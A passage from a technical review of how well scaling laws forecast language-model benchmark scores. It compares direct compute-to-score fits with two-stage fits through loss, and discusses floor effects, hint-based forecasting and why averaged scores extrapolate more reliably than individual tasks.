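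The ceilings for the remaining two benchmarks, 0.78 on Winogrande and 0.51 on WebQS (a set of factual questions), were implausible. The models in the fit were still far from perfect on both, so their scores gave little indication of where the curve would level off. Even so, the error in the WebQS forecast fell from 1.7 to 0.3 points. A wrong ceiling can have little effect on accuracy over a short extrapolation, but it would matter for a much larger model, since the WebQS ceiling rules out any score above 51%.

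The drop in mean error from 2.0 to 1.5 points is not all due to the ceiling. The researchers also used a different fitting procedure for this version, and errors changed even on benchmarks where the ceiling stayed at 1.

### Fitting the average directly

Krajewski and colleagues fit each benchmark separately, so their headline error of 2.0 points is the average of the errors on individual benchmarks. It doesn't measure how well they could predict the average score. The error in predicting the average depends on how far overestimates on some benchmarks would cancel underestimates on others, and the published errors don't show whether each prediction was too high or too low.

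An appendix to the same paper reports a pilot study with a more direct test. The researchers averaged the corrected scores on ten benchmarks and fitted the two-constant law to that average. They again used models with 20 tokens per parameter and held out those above 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The forecasts missed by 1.16 corrected points on average, a relative error of 2.1%.

Converted to the corrected scale, the errors for the same ten benchmarks have a mean of about 2.2 points, so predicting the average score roughly halved the error. If the errors on the ten benchmarks had been independent and similar in size, averaging would have cut the error to about 0.7 points, so some of it was probably common to many benchmarks. This comparison is rough because the two sets of fits used different procedures and rules for excluding runs.

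The pilot also left out the hardest cases. The researchers dropped LBPP because only large models score well enough on it to provide useful data. GSM8K, which had the largest error in the main test, isn't among the ten benchmarks either, and the appendix doesn't include a reason. The researchers also excluded every model that scored less than 5 points above chance on any of the ten. A developer following this rule has to train small models that score at least 5 points above chance on every benchmark in the average, including programming.

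The pilot therefore supports a direct law for the average, but only for one set of benchmarks, one training recipe and a short extrapolation. The researchers chose the formula only because it had worked for single benchmarks, and they suggest trying a broken power law with several bends next.

Xu et al. (2026), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, use a method between direct and two-stage fits. They divide the evaluation set into clusters, use a scaling law to predict scores on the predictable clusters, and then map the result to a score on the full set, so the intermediate quantity is itself a benchmark score. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average prediction error over eight benchmarks was 1.55%. Like the 2.0 points above, this is an average of errors on separate benchmarks.

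### Model size, training data and repeated attempts

To allow for different token-to-parameter ratios, Krajewski and colleagues extend their formula to

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

with N for parameters and D for training tokens. This has the same form as the usual loss formula, minus the irreducible term.

The published coefficients for ARC-Easy show how much the split between parameters and tokens can matter. With 3.77 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, a model with 17.6 billion parameters and 357 billion tokens should score 79.8%, while one with 6.3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens should score 76.5%. The second model should score about 3 points lower, but it has only about a third as many parameters.

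To test the extended formula, the researchers held out all runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and all runs with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest of their five ratios. The mean error was 1.8 points on the held-out runs and 0.9 points on the runs used for the fit.

Another extension predicts pass-at-k on programming tests, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. At fixed compute, the negative log of the pass rate falls roughly as a power of k, and it falls faster for models with more compute. The researchers fitted this pattern on HumanEval with up to 32 attempts and runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The mean error on held-out combinations of compute and attempts was 2.8 points.

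### Where the direct law becomes unreliable

A direct fit can only learn from models that score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues found that each benchmark has a compute threshold below which extrapolation is unreliable. They recommend that forecasters state the threshold they used. They count a fit as successful if its relative error is below 10%.

The threshold depends on the training data as well as the benchmark. The researchers trained a second series of models on C4 alone, with 44 compute budgets up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The formula still fitted eight of the benchmarks well, but the models scored at chance on mathematics and programming, so there was no trend to fit. In the main series, mathematics and programming scores rose steadily at similar compute.

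Even a short extrapolation can be inaccurate if the scores have only just begun to rise, as the GSM8K forecasts by van Adrichem and colleagues show. Scores in their series of models stay close to zero until about 10²² FLOP. Even when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOP, a standard sigmoid fitted to compute and accuracy predicted only about half the actual score of a model with 10²³ FLOP, an error of 12 points. The extrapolation factor was 10, not much more than the 6.7 in Apple's test.

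Krajewski and colleagues used one standard architecture and one set of training settings, and the exponents may change with either. They tested models right after pretraining, so the formula leaves out the effects of instruction tuning and other later training. They also report average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals, so a developer can't tell from the formula how far off a particular forecast is likely to be.

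### Forecasts without a fixed formula

Hu and colleagues try to forecast accuracy without choosing a curve, and to give intervals for their forecasts. Their neural network, NeuNeu, learns from 144 earlier training runs how accuracy tends to change as training continues. The runs cover six model sizes, from 90 million to a billion parameters, and 24 training datasets. The network predicts a model's accuracy at a later point in its training run from the accuracies it has reached so far, the compute between them, and the probabilities the model currently gives to 256,000 words of text.

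It needs the first 20% of the target's training, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start it. Its error was lower than that of logistic fits (1.99% compared with 3.56%), but this doesn't show that it beats a direct law, because the logistic fits predicted accuracy from loss rather than from compute. The researchers also gave them the target's actual loss at the point to be predicted, which made them equivalent to a two-stage fit whose first stage had no error.

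This gave the logistic fits information from the future, but not the target's own early scores, which NeuNeu had. That access alone doesn't explain the difference, because an older network for extrapolating learning curves was also given the early scores and did only about as well as the logistic fits. NeuNeu's training on language models' records seems to matter more. A version that used only past accuracies, without the word probabilities, achieved about 90% of the reduction in error.

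NeuNeu's improvement over the logistic fit varied by task. Its mean error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, compared with 4.0 for the logistic fit, and 5.3 on BoolQ, compared with 6.5. Errors can also be low because scores barely change. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training runs gave an error of 3.9 points, only slightly more than the logistic fit's 3.6. NeuNeu's error was 2.0.

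The network also transferred to unfamiliar models, including some with up to 12 billion parameters and one that isn't a standard transformer. On 13 tasks withheld from its training, it had lower error than logistic curves fitted to those tasks. Its intervals were close to calibrated, as those meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic fits.

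All 66 tasks have a fixed set of answers to choose from, so the results may not carry over to benchmarks where the model writes its own answers. Hu and colleagues also score each task separately, as Krajewski and colleagues do in their main test, and don't report how accurately the network predicts an average over tasks.

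## The sceptical view: benchmark scores often fail to extrapolate

Most of the forecasts described so far come from researchers who were proposing a method and chose benchmarks on which it had a chance of working. Other researchers have looked at the benchmarks these choices left out, and their objections apply to both two-stage and direct fits. A two-stage fit through loss needs a stable relationship between loss and score, and a direct fit needs one between compute and score. If the training recipe stays fixed, loss falls steadily as compute rises, so a score that varies erratically with loss will also vary erratically with compute.

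### Most tasks do not follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. For each task, they checked whether the score follows a straight line once the loss has gone through a simple transformation, such as turning it into perplexity. It did on only 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

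- inverse: scores get worse as loss falls
- nonmonotonic: scores change direction
- noisy: scores improve but scatter widely
- trendless: scores show no clear pattern
- breakthrough: scores stay flat, then rise sharply

Some of the 61% of tasks may still be forecastable, because the breakthrough group contains tasks that a sigmoid describes better than a line, and many two-stage methods fit a sigmoid. The researchers also judged how closely a line fits the existing results, not how well it predicts a held-out model, so a task can pass that check and still depart from the line at larger scales. A task with no trend may have been too hard for the models tested, which had at most 6.9 billion parameters.

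Averaging removes most of this irregularity. Gadre and colleagues' forecast for the average of all 46 tasks was off by less than 3%, even though most of those tasks are irregular by this classification. They also predicted their main average of 17 tasks well, although it includes CommonsenseQA, whose scores change direction in their data. Hu and colleagues, who include the sceptics Lourie and Cho, agree that performance averaged over many domains follows a smooth curve while performance on individual tasks does not.

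### Changing the data or the test

A trend can also depend on choices that seem minor. To compare models trained on different text, a researcher has to measure their loss on some common validation text. Lourie and colleagues tried two, the web text C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages, and compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama:

| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
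|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both training sets give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns show the same models and scores. Only each model's horizontal position changes, by the same amount on every benchmark. Switching to code makes C4 look better on both benchmarks, because models trained on C4 have a high loss on code for their level of ability. An average over benchmarks would shift in the same way. Fitting a separate curve for each training dataset, as Gadre and colleagues did, removes the problem, but then the curve for one dataset can't predict the results of another.

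The test setup also affects the scaling trend. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of a second project, DataDecide, on the ten tasks the two shared. They measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4 to put both sets of results on the same scale. Three tasks showed clearly different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one project and improved cleanly in the other. MMLU scores improved in both, but the trends differed in noise and shape. BoolQ scores had no visible trend in DataDecide because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

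The projects differed in model architecture, prompts, number of worked examples and, for CommonsenseQA, number of answer options. One version of the testing software had a wrong answer key for the SIQA benchmark. Such details affect each benchmark differently, so their effects should partly cancel in an average, whereas a narrow range of losses weakens the evidence for every benchmark at once. Using one test setup for the ladder and the target avoids most of these differences. The comparison draws on only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice, since better measurement may make scores more predictable.

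### Why accuracy depends on the wrong answers

For multiple-choice benchmarks, there is a more specific explanation of why accuracy is harder to predict than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of public models on twelve benchmarks. They followed each question through the calculation that turns a model's output into a score:

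1. Take the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text among everything it could write.
2. Convert the log-likelihood into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the answer options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. Score the question 1 if the right answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

After each step, the researchers calculated how strongly each question's result correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation for log-likelihood was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Converting the log-likelihood into a probability did not change rank correlations, because the models stay in the same order. Dividing the probability by the total for all answer options cut that share of questions to about 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered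 it further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

The link weakens at the division because this step brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on a four-option question. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model chooses the right one. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong answer, it chooses that answer instead, even though its loss on the right answer is the same.

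In the invented example below, the probability of the right answer doubles from each model to the next, so the loss on that answer falls steadily. The probabilities of the four options add up to much less than 100% because the model could also write many other texts.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong A | Wrong B | Wrong C | Right answer's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 33% | 1 |
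| Medium | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 25% | 0 |
| Large | 4% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1 |

The medium model has learned more about the right answer than the small one, but it has also learned to favour a tempting wrong answer. Using a smoother score, such as the Brier score, does not solve this. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal share, which is 100% for the right answer and 0% for the others. It correlated with compute slightly better than accuracy did, but it could not restore the original correlation because it also depends on the wrong answers.

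Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these shifts between wrong answers do not average out, because accuracy depends on them nonlinearly. This is only partly right, because random shifts from question to question do cancel. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on each of 1,000 questions. On 500 of them, the remaining 0.6 goes to a single wrong answer, and on the other 500 it is spread evenly over the wrong answers. The model scores 50%, and it would still score 50% if the two groups of questions were swapped. But if a larger model puts the 0.6 on a single wrong answer for only 300 questions, it scores 70%, although its loss on the right answers is the same.

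A forecast through task loss can thus work if the number of tempting wrong answers changes regularly as models grow. This seems to be the case on large benchmarks, since Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts ignored the wrong answers and still came within about 2 points on MMLU and HellaSwag. How tempting the wrong answers are also depends on how the designers wrote each benchmark, so averaging over benchmarks should reduce the remaining error. Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations and did not test forecasts, so their results explain why forecasting is difficult but do not show how large the errors would be.

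They suggest predicting the probability of each wrong answer to each question separately. On several benchmarks, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, so there may be a usable trend. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones vary by several orders of magnitude.

### When every small model scores near zero

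On some benchmarks, all the small models fail, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied this floor problem on Delphi, a public series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, every model below 10²² FLOP scores between 0.5% and 2%.

A sigmoid fitted to such flat data can predict almost anything. For AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the researchers fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. It predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100%, but the actual score was about 12%.

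A benchmark at the floor contributes a constant to the average until its score starts to rise. Suppose a developer averages 20 benchmarks, and every model in the ladder scores zero on eight of them. If the target model reaches 30% on four of those eight, the average rises by 6 points, which the developer could not have predicted from the ladder's scores on those benchmarks. These errors can't cancel each other out, because a score of zero can only go up.

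A curve fitted to the average can still account for benchmarks that rise above floor scores only in larger models, if other benchmarks began to rise at a similar rate among the small models used for the fit. The trend then already includes the effect of such rises. The prediction will be too low if many hard benchmarks start to rise just beyond the largest small model. Developers often avoid this problem by leaving such benchmarks out, so the good results for averages come mainly from easier tests. Patel and colleagues noted in May 2026 that earlier methods had not been tested on hard reasoning benchmarks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

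### Making the benchmark easier

van Adrichem and colleagues get around the floor by giving the small models hints, which come in three kinds:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each word that the tested model writes.

Under masking with half of the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scores above 7% on GSM8K. The full formula adds a floor and a ceiling to the logistic curve in C, the logarithm of compute, and H, the hint level:

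score = max(F, B + (A − B) · logistic(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

F is the score at the floor, A is the ceiling, and B is the lower end of the S-shaped curve. The formula makes help and compute interchangeable, so above the floor, raising H by β₁/β₂ has the same effect as multiplying compute by ten.

Take an invented case with β₁ = 1, β₂ = 5, β₃ = −24, a ceiling of 100%, and no floor. A model with 10²⁰ FLOP has C = 20:

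| Compute (FLOP) | Hint level | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0 | 1.8% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2 | 4.7% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.4 | 11.9% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.6 | 26.9% |
| 10²³ | 0 | 26.9% |

With enough help, the small model's score indicates how a model with 1,000 times the compute would score without help. The forecaster still needs several small models to learn how much extra compute would raise the score as much as a hint does.

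The help has to reveal differences in ability. As a control, models were given the right answer with probability H. A model whose score without help is a then scores H + (1 − H)a. All models with a = 0 score the same at every hint level, so the extra data can't be used to tell which of them is closer to solving the problems. Parts of a worked solution are more informative, because a stronger model can do more with them.

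Logit mixing gave the best results on Delphi, including the GSM8K forecast that missed by 3 points, compared with 13 for a standard fit. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was given the worked solution. The researchers repeated the forecast with nine sets of small models. The error averaged 3.3 points and was greatest, at 6.6 points, when the largest model in the fit had only 0.03% of the target's compute.

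They tested truncation and masking more widely, on Delphi and on released Qwen and Gemma models, and averaged the two methods' forecasts. The average beat the standard fit in 17 of 19 cases. On Qwen2.5, where the standard fit had missed by 88 points, the hinted forecast missed by 3.

The drop in median error from 21 points to 4.3 is large, but such results depend on careful measurement. For most compute budgets, the Delphi results are averages over three models trained from different random starting points. With only one model per budget, the average error of the logit-mixing forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Delphi is also the only true ladder in the study, since the other families consist of finished models whose training may have differed in more than scale.

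van Adrichem and colleagues forecast each benchmark separately, so their results don't show how much hints would improve a forecast of an average. The natural use would be to apply them only to the benchmarks at the floor, forecast the others in the usual way, and average the results. That would remove the errors that all point in the same direction, at the cost of many extra tests.

### Errors that every task inherits

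Extrapolation sometimes fails at predicting loss, before any benchmark is involved. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how well very small models, with 4 to 34 million parameters, predict the loss of larger ones. The outcome depended mostly on hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, the researchers could not find a reliable scaling law. A clear law appeared with 64 combinations, but they needed 256 to predict the loss of larger models accurately.

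Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer does the same small amount of tuning at every size, the smallest models will therefore tend to fall furthest short of their best possible loss, and the fitted curve will be too steep.

For example, suppose the true loss is 2.60 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 2.40 at 10²⁰, and falls by 0.10 with each tenfold increase in compute. Poor tuning raises the smaller model's loss to 2.70. A straight line through the two points then predicts a loss of 1.95 at 10²³ FLOP, when the true value is 2.10. With the curve that Gadre and colleagues fitted for RedPajama, that mistake makes the predicted average error rate about 5.6 points too low. Adding more benchmarks to the average would not correct this or any other error in the forecast loss.

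The irreducible loss remains uncertain even when the small models are well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the samples gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss. This uncertainty can reverse a conclusion about which design is better. The researchers compared two designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal values, and one eventually overtook the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if both shared the same value.

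Two-stage and direct fits are also both prone to error when the target model's training data differs from the ladder's, because changing the data changes the relationship between loss and score. Hu and colleagues tested logistic curves on models whose training data, size and architecture differed from those of the models used in the fit. Even when given the new models' true loss, the curves had an average error across tasks about four times as high as on models that differed only in their random starting point.

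The data may matter more than the architecture. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues kept the training data fixed, both architectures they tested followed the same curve from loss to accuracy on several easy benchmarks. Loss can also become harder to forecast on text unlike the training data. When Gadre and colleagues forecast the loss of models trained on English web text, their forecasts for code had large errors in many cases, although those for German were reliable.

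The table sorts the failures by what averaging can do about them.

| Failure | Mostly specific to a task? | Effect of averaging over benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular trend on one benchmark | Yes | Largely cancels |
| Tempting wrong answers | Probably | Should shrink, but lacks a direct test |
| Different prompts or answer formats | Yes | Partly cancels |
| Many benchmarks at the floor | No | Remains, usually as a forecast that is too low |
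| Poorly tuned small models | No | Remains |
| Uncertain irreducible loss | No | Remains |
| New training data | No | Remains |

A developer can estimate the shared part of the error before paying for the large run. They leave the largest of the small models out of the fit, forecast its score on each benchmark, and check whether each forecast is too high or too low. If the errors are split evenly between the two directions, averaging will remove much of them. If nearly all are in the same direction, the forecast of the average will be almost as far off as a typical forecast for a single benchmark. This test can't detect benchmarks where scores rise above the floor only at a larger scale, so those need either hints or a separate forecast.

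## Direct and two-stage fits compared on the same data

Three research groups have compared direct and two-stage fits on their own models. Krajewski and colleagues found direct fits clearly more accurate, but Bhagia and colleagues and Chen, Huang and colleagues found that two-stage fits, which predict loss first, were more accurate. Differences in the experiments' formulas, data and extrapolation distances explain much of this disagreement.

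### How the errors combine

Let L be the large model's true loss and g the true curve from loss to score. A two-stage forecast has an error δL in the loss and an error δg in the curve. The error in the score is then approximately

g′(L)·δL + δg(L)

Here g′(L) is the slope of the curve at the model's loss, and δg(L) is the error that would remain if the forecaster knew the true loss.

The logistic curve from the earlier invented example runs from 0.25 to 1 with a steepness of 10 per unit of loss. At its midpoint, where the slope is 1.875, a loss error of 0.03 changes the predicted score by about 5.6 points. For a model nine tenths of the way from chance to a perfect score, the same loss error changes it by only 2 points, because the curve is flatter there.

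The two errors can cancel or add up. If they are independent, with standard deviations σ_L and σ_g, the standard deviation of the score error is

√[(g′σ_L)² + σ_g²]

At the midpoint, with σ_g at 1 point, this gives 2.1 points if σ_L is 0.01 and 5.7 points if σ_L is 0.03. In the second case, even a perfect curve from loss to score would hardly improve the forecast.

Bhagia and colleagues report enough to separate the errors from the two stages. When they gave the second stage the actual task loss of their 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, its mean relative errors were 3.7% and 3.5%. With the forecast loss, the errors rose to about 6% for both models. The stage that contributed more error varied by benchmark. On OpenBookQA, the loss forecast for the 7B model was off by 1.3% but the score forecast missed by 5.2 points, so most of the error came from the second stage. On CommonsenseQA,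 the loss forecast was off by 11.7% but the score forecast missed by 3.1 points.

If one general loss predicts every benchmark, the error in the forecast average is

(mean slope) × δL + (mean of the δg errors)

Averaging can cancel much of the second term, but the first shrinks only to the extent that some benchmarks are on flatter parts of their curves. For example, suppose two benchmarks have the curve above, one at its midpoint and the other at a loss 0.2 below its midpoint. A loss error of 0.03 shifts the predicted score by 5.6 points on the first benchmark and 2.4 on the second, so the average is off by 4 points.

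### Two formulas make one curve

Chaining a power law for loss and a logistic curve for the score gives a single function of compute:

S(C) = f + (c − f) / (1 + exp[k(E + aC^(−α) − L₀)])

A forecaster could fit this directly to compute and scores, without measuring loss. Conversely, the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues, −log Q = A/C^α, can be written as a two-stage forecast in which the loss is A/C^α and the corrected score Q is e^(−loss).

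The two fits differ in which data determine their constants. A two-stage fit determines E, a and α from the losses alone, and the other constants from pairs of losses and scores. Neither stage fits scores directly to compute. A direct fit does, so its constants can compensate if the assumed shape of the loss curve is slightly wrong.

A direct fit has less data to work with, because it can make little use of checkpoints or of models that score at chance. The chained curve also has five constants that scores alone can determine (f, c, α, ka and k(E − L₀)), which is a lot to estimate from a handful of finished models. Simple direct formulas avoid this problem by assuming more about the shape of the curve.

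### The test that favors direct fits

Krajewski and colleagues fitted four methods, two direct and two two-stage, to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of larger models. Both two-stage methods first predicted task loss and then converted it to accuracy, one with a straight line and the other with a logistic curve.

| Method | Mean error on held-out runs | Root-mean-square error on fitted runs | R² on fitted runs |
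|---|---|---|---|
| Two-constant law | 1.5 points | 1.1 points | 0.986 |
| Broken power law | 2.0 points | 0.7 points | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 4.4 points | 2.3 points | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 4.7 points | 1.7 points | 0.974 |

The researchers describe these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but their results for all twelve give 2.0 points for the two-constant law and 2.5 for the broken power law. The lower figures match the averages for just five benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The comparison therefore seems to leave out mathematics, programming and every other task where the model writes its own answer. Direct fits should be most useful on those tasks.

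The size of the advantage is uncertain because there are so few benchmarks. Across them, the errors had a standard deviation of 3.4 points for the straight-line method and 2.4 points for the logistic method. But the result doesn't depend on a single compute cutoff. When the researchers varied the maximum compute of the runs in the fit, the two-stage methods generally had larger errors than direct fits, and they needed runs with much more compute before their relative error was reliably below 10%.

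In Krajewski and colleagues' averages, the two-stage fits had lower R² values than the direct fits and about twice the error on the fitted runs. Part of their disadvantage was therefore present before any extrapolation, as one would expect from a method that never fits the final score to compute. Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors, and write that the two-stage fits often match the training data better than the direct fits but extrapolate worse. This contradicts their averages but is true of one example they show, in which the logistic two-stage fit matches the ARC-Challenge data better than the broken power law does.

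Over the same five benchmarks, logistic curves predicting accuracy from task loss had root-mean-square errors of about 1 point on average, much less than the full forecast's 4.7-point error. This suggests that most of the error came from the loss forecast. On the example curve above, a loss error of 0.025 at the midpoint would cause a 4.7-point miss. But the second stage may also have contributed, because a curve that fits the data closely can still extrapolate poorly.

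### The tests that favor going through loss

Chen, Huang and colleagues compared their two-stage method, FLP, with a direct fit on the same 12 small models. FLP was more accurate on all six benchmarks for both target models. The direct formula was

P = (C / C_M)^(α_M)

where P is the raw score and C_M and α_M are fitted constants. This formula is a weak competitor. It has no chance level and no ceiling, so the predicted score rises without limit as compute grows.

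The researchers present this baseline as a test of whether combining their two stages into one formula would work. But combining their stages gives

P = w₀ + w₁(C / C_N)^(α_N)

where α_N is negative because loss falls with compute. As compute grows, this curve levels off at w₀, which the baseline lacks. The experiment therefore changed the formula as well as the data, and its result can't show which change mattered.

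A second comparison in their appendix is fairer. It makes the direct forecasts with the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4, a power law for the logarithm of the score, which is nearly the same as Krajewski and colleagues' law. FLP still did better on every benchmark, and the direct forecasts were very unstable on HumanEval and TriviaQA, so a poor choice of formula can't fully explain why the direct forecasts did worse.

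Chen, Huang and colleagues attribute the instability to a lack of data. On most benchmarks, only about three of their 12 small models scored above chance. By contrast, Krajewski and colleagues list 13 runs between 5 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP with about 20 tokens per parameter. On the easier benchmarks, much smaller models also scored above chance. Chen, Huang and colleagues don't describe correcting for chance in their direct fits. Without that correction, the formula would be a poor match for the three multiple-choice benchmarks.

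Meta's two-stage method for Llama 3 also used loss, but it forecast poorly on the same small models. It used task loss and a logistic curve, while FLP used general loss and a straight line. On these models, the choice of loss and curve mattered, as did the number of stages.

Bhagia and colleagues report the largest gap. Their two-stage forecasts of accuracy missed by about 4 points on average, while one-step forecasts from parameters and tokens had average errors above 30 points. That is worse than guessing 50% for every benchmark, which would have missed by about 19 points, judging by the 7B model's scores, which can be worked out from the published errors.

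So the experiment shows that this one-step fit was unsuitable, but not that every direct fit would be. The task was also much harder than in the other two studies, because the extrapolation was much longer. The two-stage method used checkpoints and the artificial point at zero loss to help determine the upper part of the curve, where a fit to 16 finished models has little data.

Their results also give a reason not to choose a method by how well it fits the small models. When the researchers predicted task loss from compute alone, instead of from parameters and tokens separately, the fit to the small models was worse on every task, but the mean error in the target's predicted loss was lower, at 4.4% instead of 5.2% for the 7B model and 5.9% instead of 6.6% for the 13B model.

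### A case in which both routes fail

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a two-stage baseline for their hinting method on the Delphi ladder. They predicted the bits per byte of worked GSM8K solutions from compute, then used a sigmoid to convert the result into accuracy. When they fitted both stages to the smaller models only, the forecast accuracy for the largest model was close to zero, which was 16 to 24 points too low.

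The loss of these models kept falling with compute, but their accuracy stayed flat. The second stage therefore had no rise in accuracy to fit, which was the same problem a direct fit had. The direct sigmoid did little better on this ladder, missing by 12 and 13 points. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the direct fits used averages over several training runs at most compute levels, while the two-stage fits used one run per level.

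The researchers then added 11 outside models, some stronger than the target, to the second stage, following a method Held had used on the same ladder. The sigmoid now fitted well, but slight errors in the loss forecasts still made the full forecasts poor when the target was far beyond the fitted models. The target's accuracy was about 26%, where a sigmoid from 0 to 100% has about three quarters of its maximum slope, so small errors in loss became large errors in accuracy.

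Even measuring the loss involves some uncertainty. The researchers used a different selection of problems and slightly different prompts from Held's, and their measurements on the same models differed from Held's by 0.84% on average and by up to 2.09%. A developer training a model stronger than any public one would also have no outside models to complete the upper part of the curve.

The method was even less suitable for families of finished chat models. In three of four families, the fitted irreducible loss was zero, its lower limit, a sign that there were too few models to estimate it.

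### When to expect each route to win

| | Krajewski and colleagues | Chen, Huang and colleagues | Bhagia and colleagues | Van Adrichem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct formula | Two-constant law or broken power law | Power law for the score or its logarithm | One step from parameters and tokens | Sigmoid |
| Small models | Many above chance | About three above chance on most benchmarks | Four sizes, 16 runs | Nearly all close to zero |
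| Second-stage data | Runs up to the compute cutoff | Checkpoints above chance | About 1,400 points, including checkpoints | Finished models, with or without 11 outside models |
| Extrapolation factor | Up to 6.7 | About 5 and 10 | About 80 and 200 | 10 or more |
| Better route | Direct | Two-stage | Two-stage | Neither reliable |

A direct fit should do best when the developer has many finished models above chance on every benchmark, keeps the token-to-parameter ratio fixed, and extrapolates by a factor of ten or less. The scores then show the shape of the curve well enough that loss adds little. Where the curve is steep, predicting loss first could make the forecast worse. In the example above, the loss forecast must be accurate to about 0.01, or 1.4% of a task loss of 0.7, for the two-stage forecast to have a typical error of about 2 points, similar to that of the direct law.

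A two-stage fit should do best when few finished models are above chance but their checkpoints cover a good part of the rise in scores. It also has an advantage when the target's token-to-parameter ratio differs from that of the fitted models, if the first stage takes parameters and tokens separately. For long extrapolations, it has an advantage only if the loss remains predictable. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the loss to within 1.3% on MMLU and HellaSwag, but their forecasts on ARC-Easy were off by 13% and 16%.

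These conditions apply when loss is the intermediate quantity. An estimated capability has different errors, and adding that intermediate step helped in three of the four comparisons in Pimpale and colleagues' backtests.

### An experiment for the average score

All these comparisons measure errors on individual benchmarks, so they don't show which route predicts an average better. A two-stage fit could lose on most benchmarks but win on the average if its errors cancel more. A decisive experiment would have to separate the effects of the formula, the data and the number of stages, using four fits to the same ladder:

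| Fit | Formula | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple direct | Two-constant law | Compute and scores of finished models |
| Chained direct | Power law inside a logistic curve | Compute and scores of finished models |
| Plain two-stage | Power law, then logistic curve | The same models, plus their losses |
| Two-stage with checkpoints | Power law, then logistic curve | The same models and losses, plus losses and scores from checkpoints |

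The two direct fits differ only in their formula. The chained direct fit and the plain two-stage fit describe the same curve, so a difference in their results would show the effect of fitting loss first. Comparing the two versions of the two-stage fit would show how much the checkpoints help.

The researchers would choose the benchmarks and their weights before fitting, and include some on which most small models score near chance. They would then predict the average score for models with 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. For each benchmark, they would report whether the forecast was too high or too low, and how far off the second stage would have been if given the true loss instead of the predicted loss.

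The experiment needs several large models, preferably trained with different recipes and each with its own ladder. A single large model provides only one example of the error that all benchmarks share, however many benchmarks are in the average.

Part of this requires no new training, because Krajewski and colleagues have released the losses and scores of their runs, the largest of which used 3.77 × 10²² FLOP. Anyone could fit the first three methods only to runs below about 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP and compare how well they extrapolate to a hundred times more compute.

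## What curve an average score should follow

A forecaster who fits one curve to an average score has to choose its formula. Researchers usually borrow one that works for single benchmarks, such as a logistic curve or a power law, or choose one because it fits the data, like the exponential curve Gadre and colleagues use to predict error from loss. Borrowing has little mathematical support, because even if every benchmark follows a logistic curve exactly, the average of the benchmarks generally doesn't. A formula can match small models' average scores well and still be far off for a large model's.

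### Averages of logistic curves

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute. Suppose task j follows a logistic curve from 0 to 1 with midpoint mⱼ and steepness kⱼ. The average over n tasks is

S̄(x) = (1/n) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−kⱼ(x − mⱼ)))

If each task's score follows a logistic curve, the average score follows a mixture of those curves. The mixture is itself logistic only if all the tasks have the same midpoint and steepness. Otherwise, its shape depends on how widely the midpoints and steepnesses vary.

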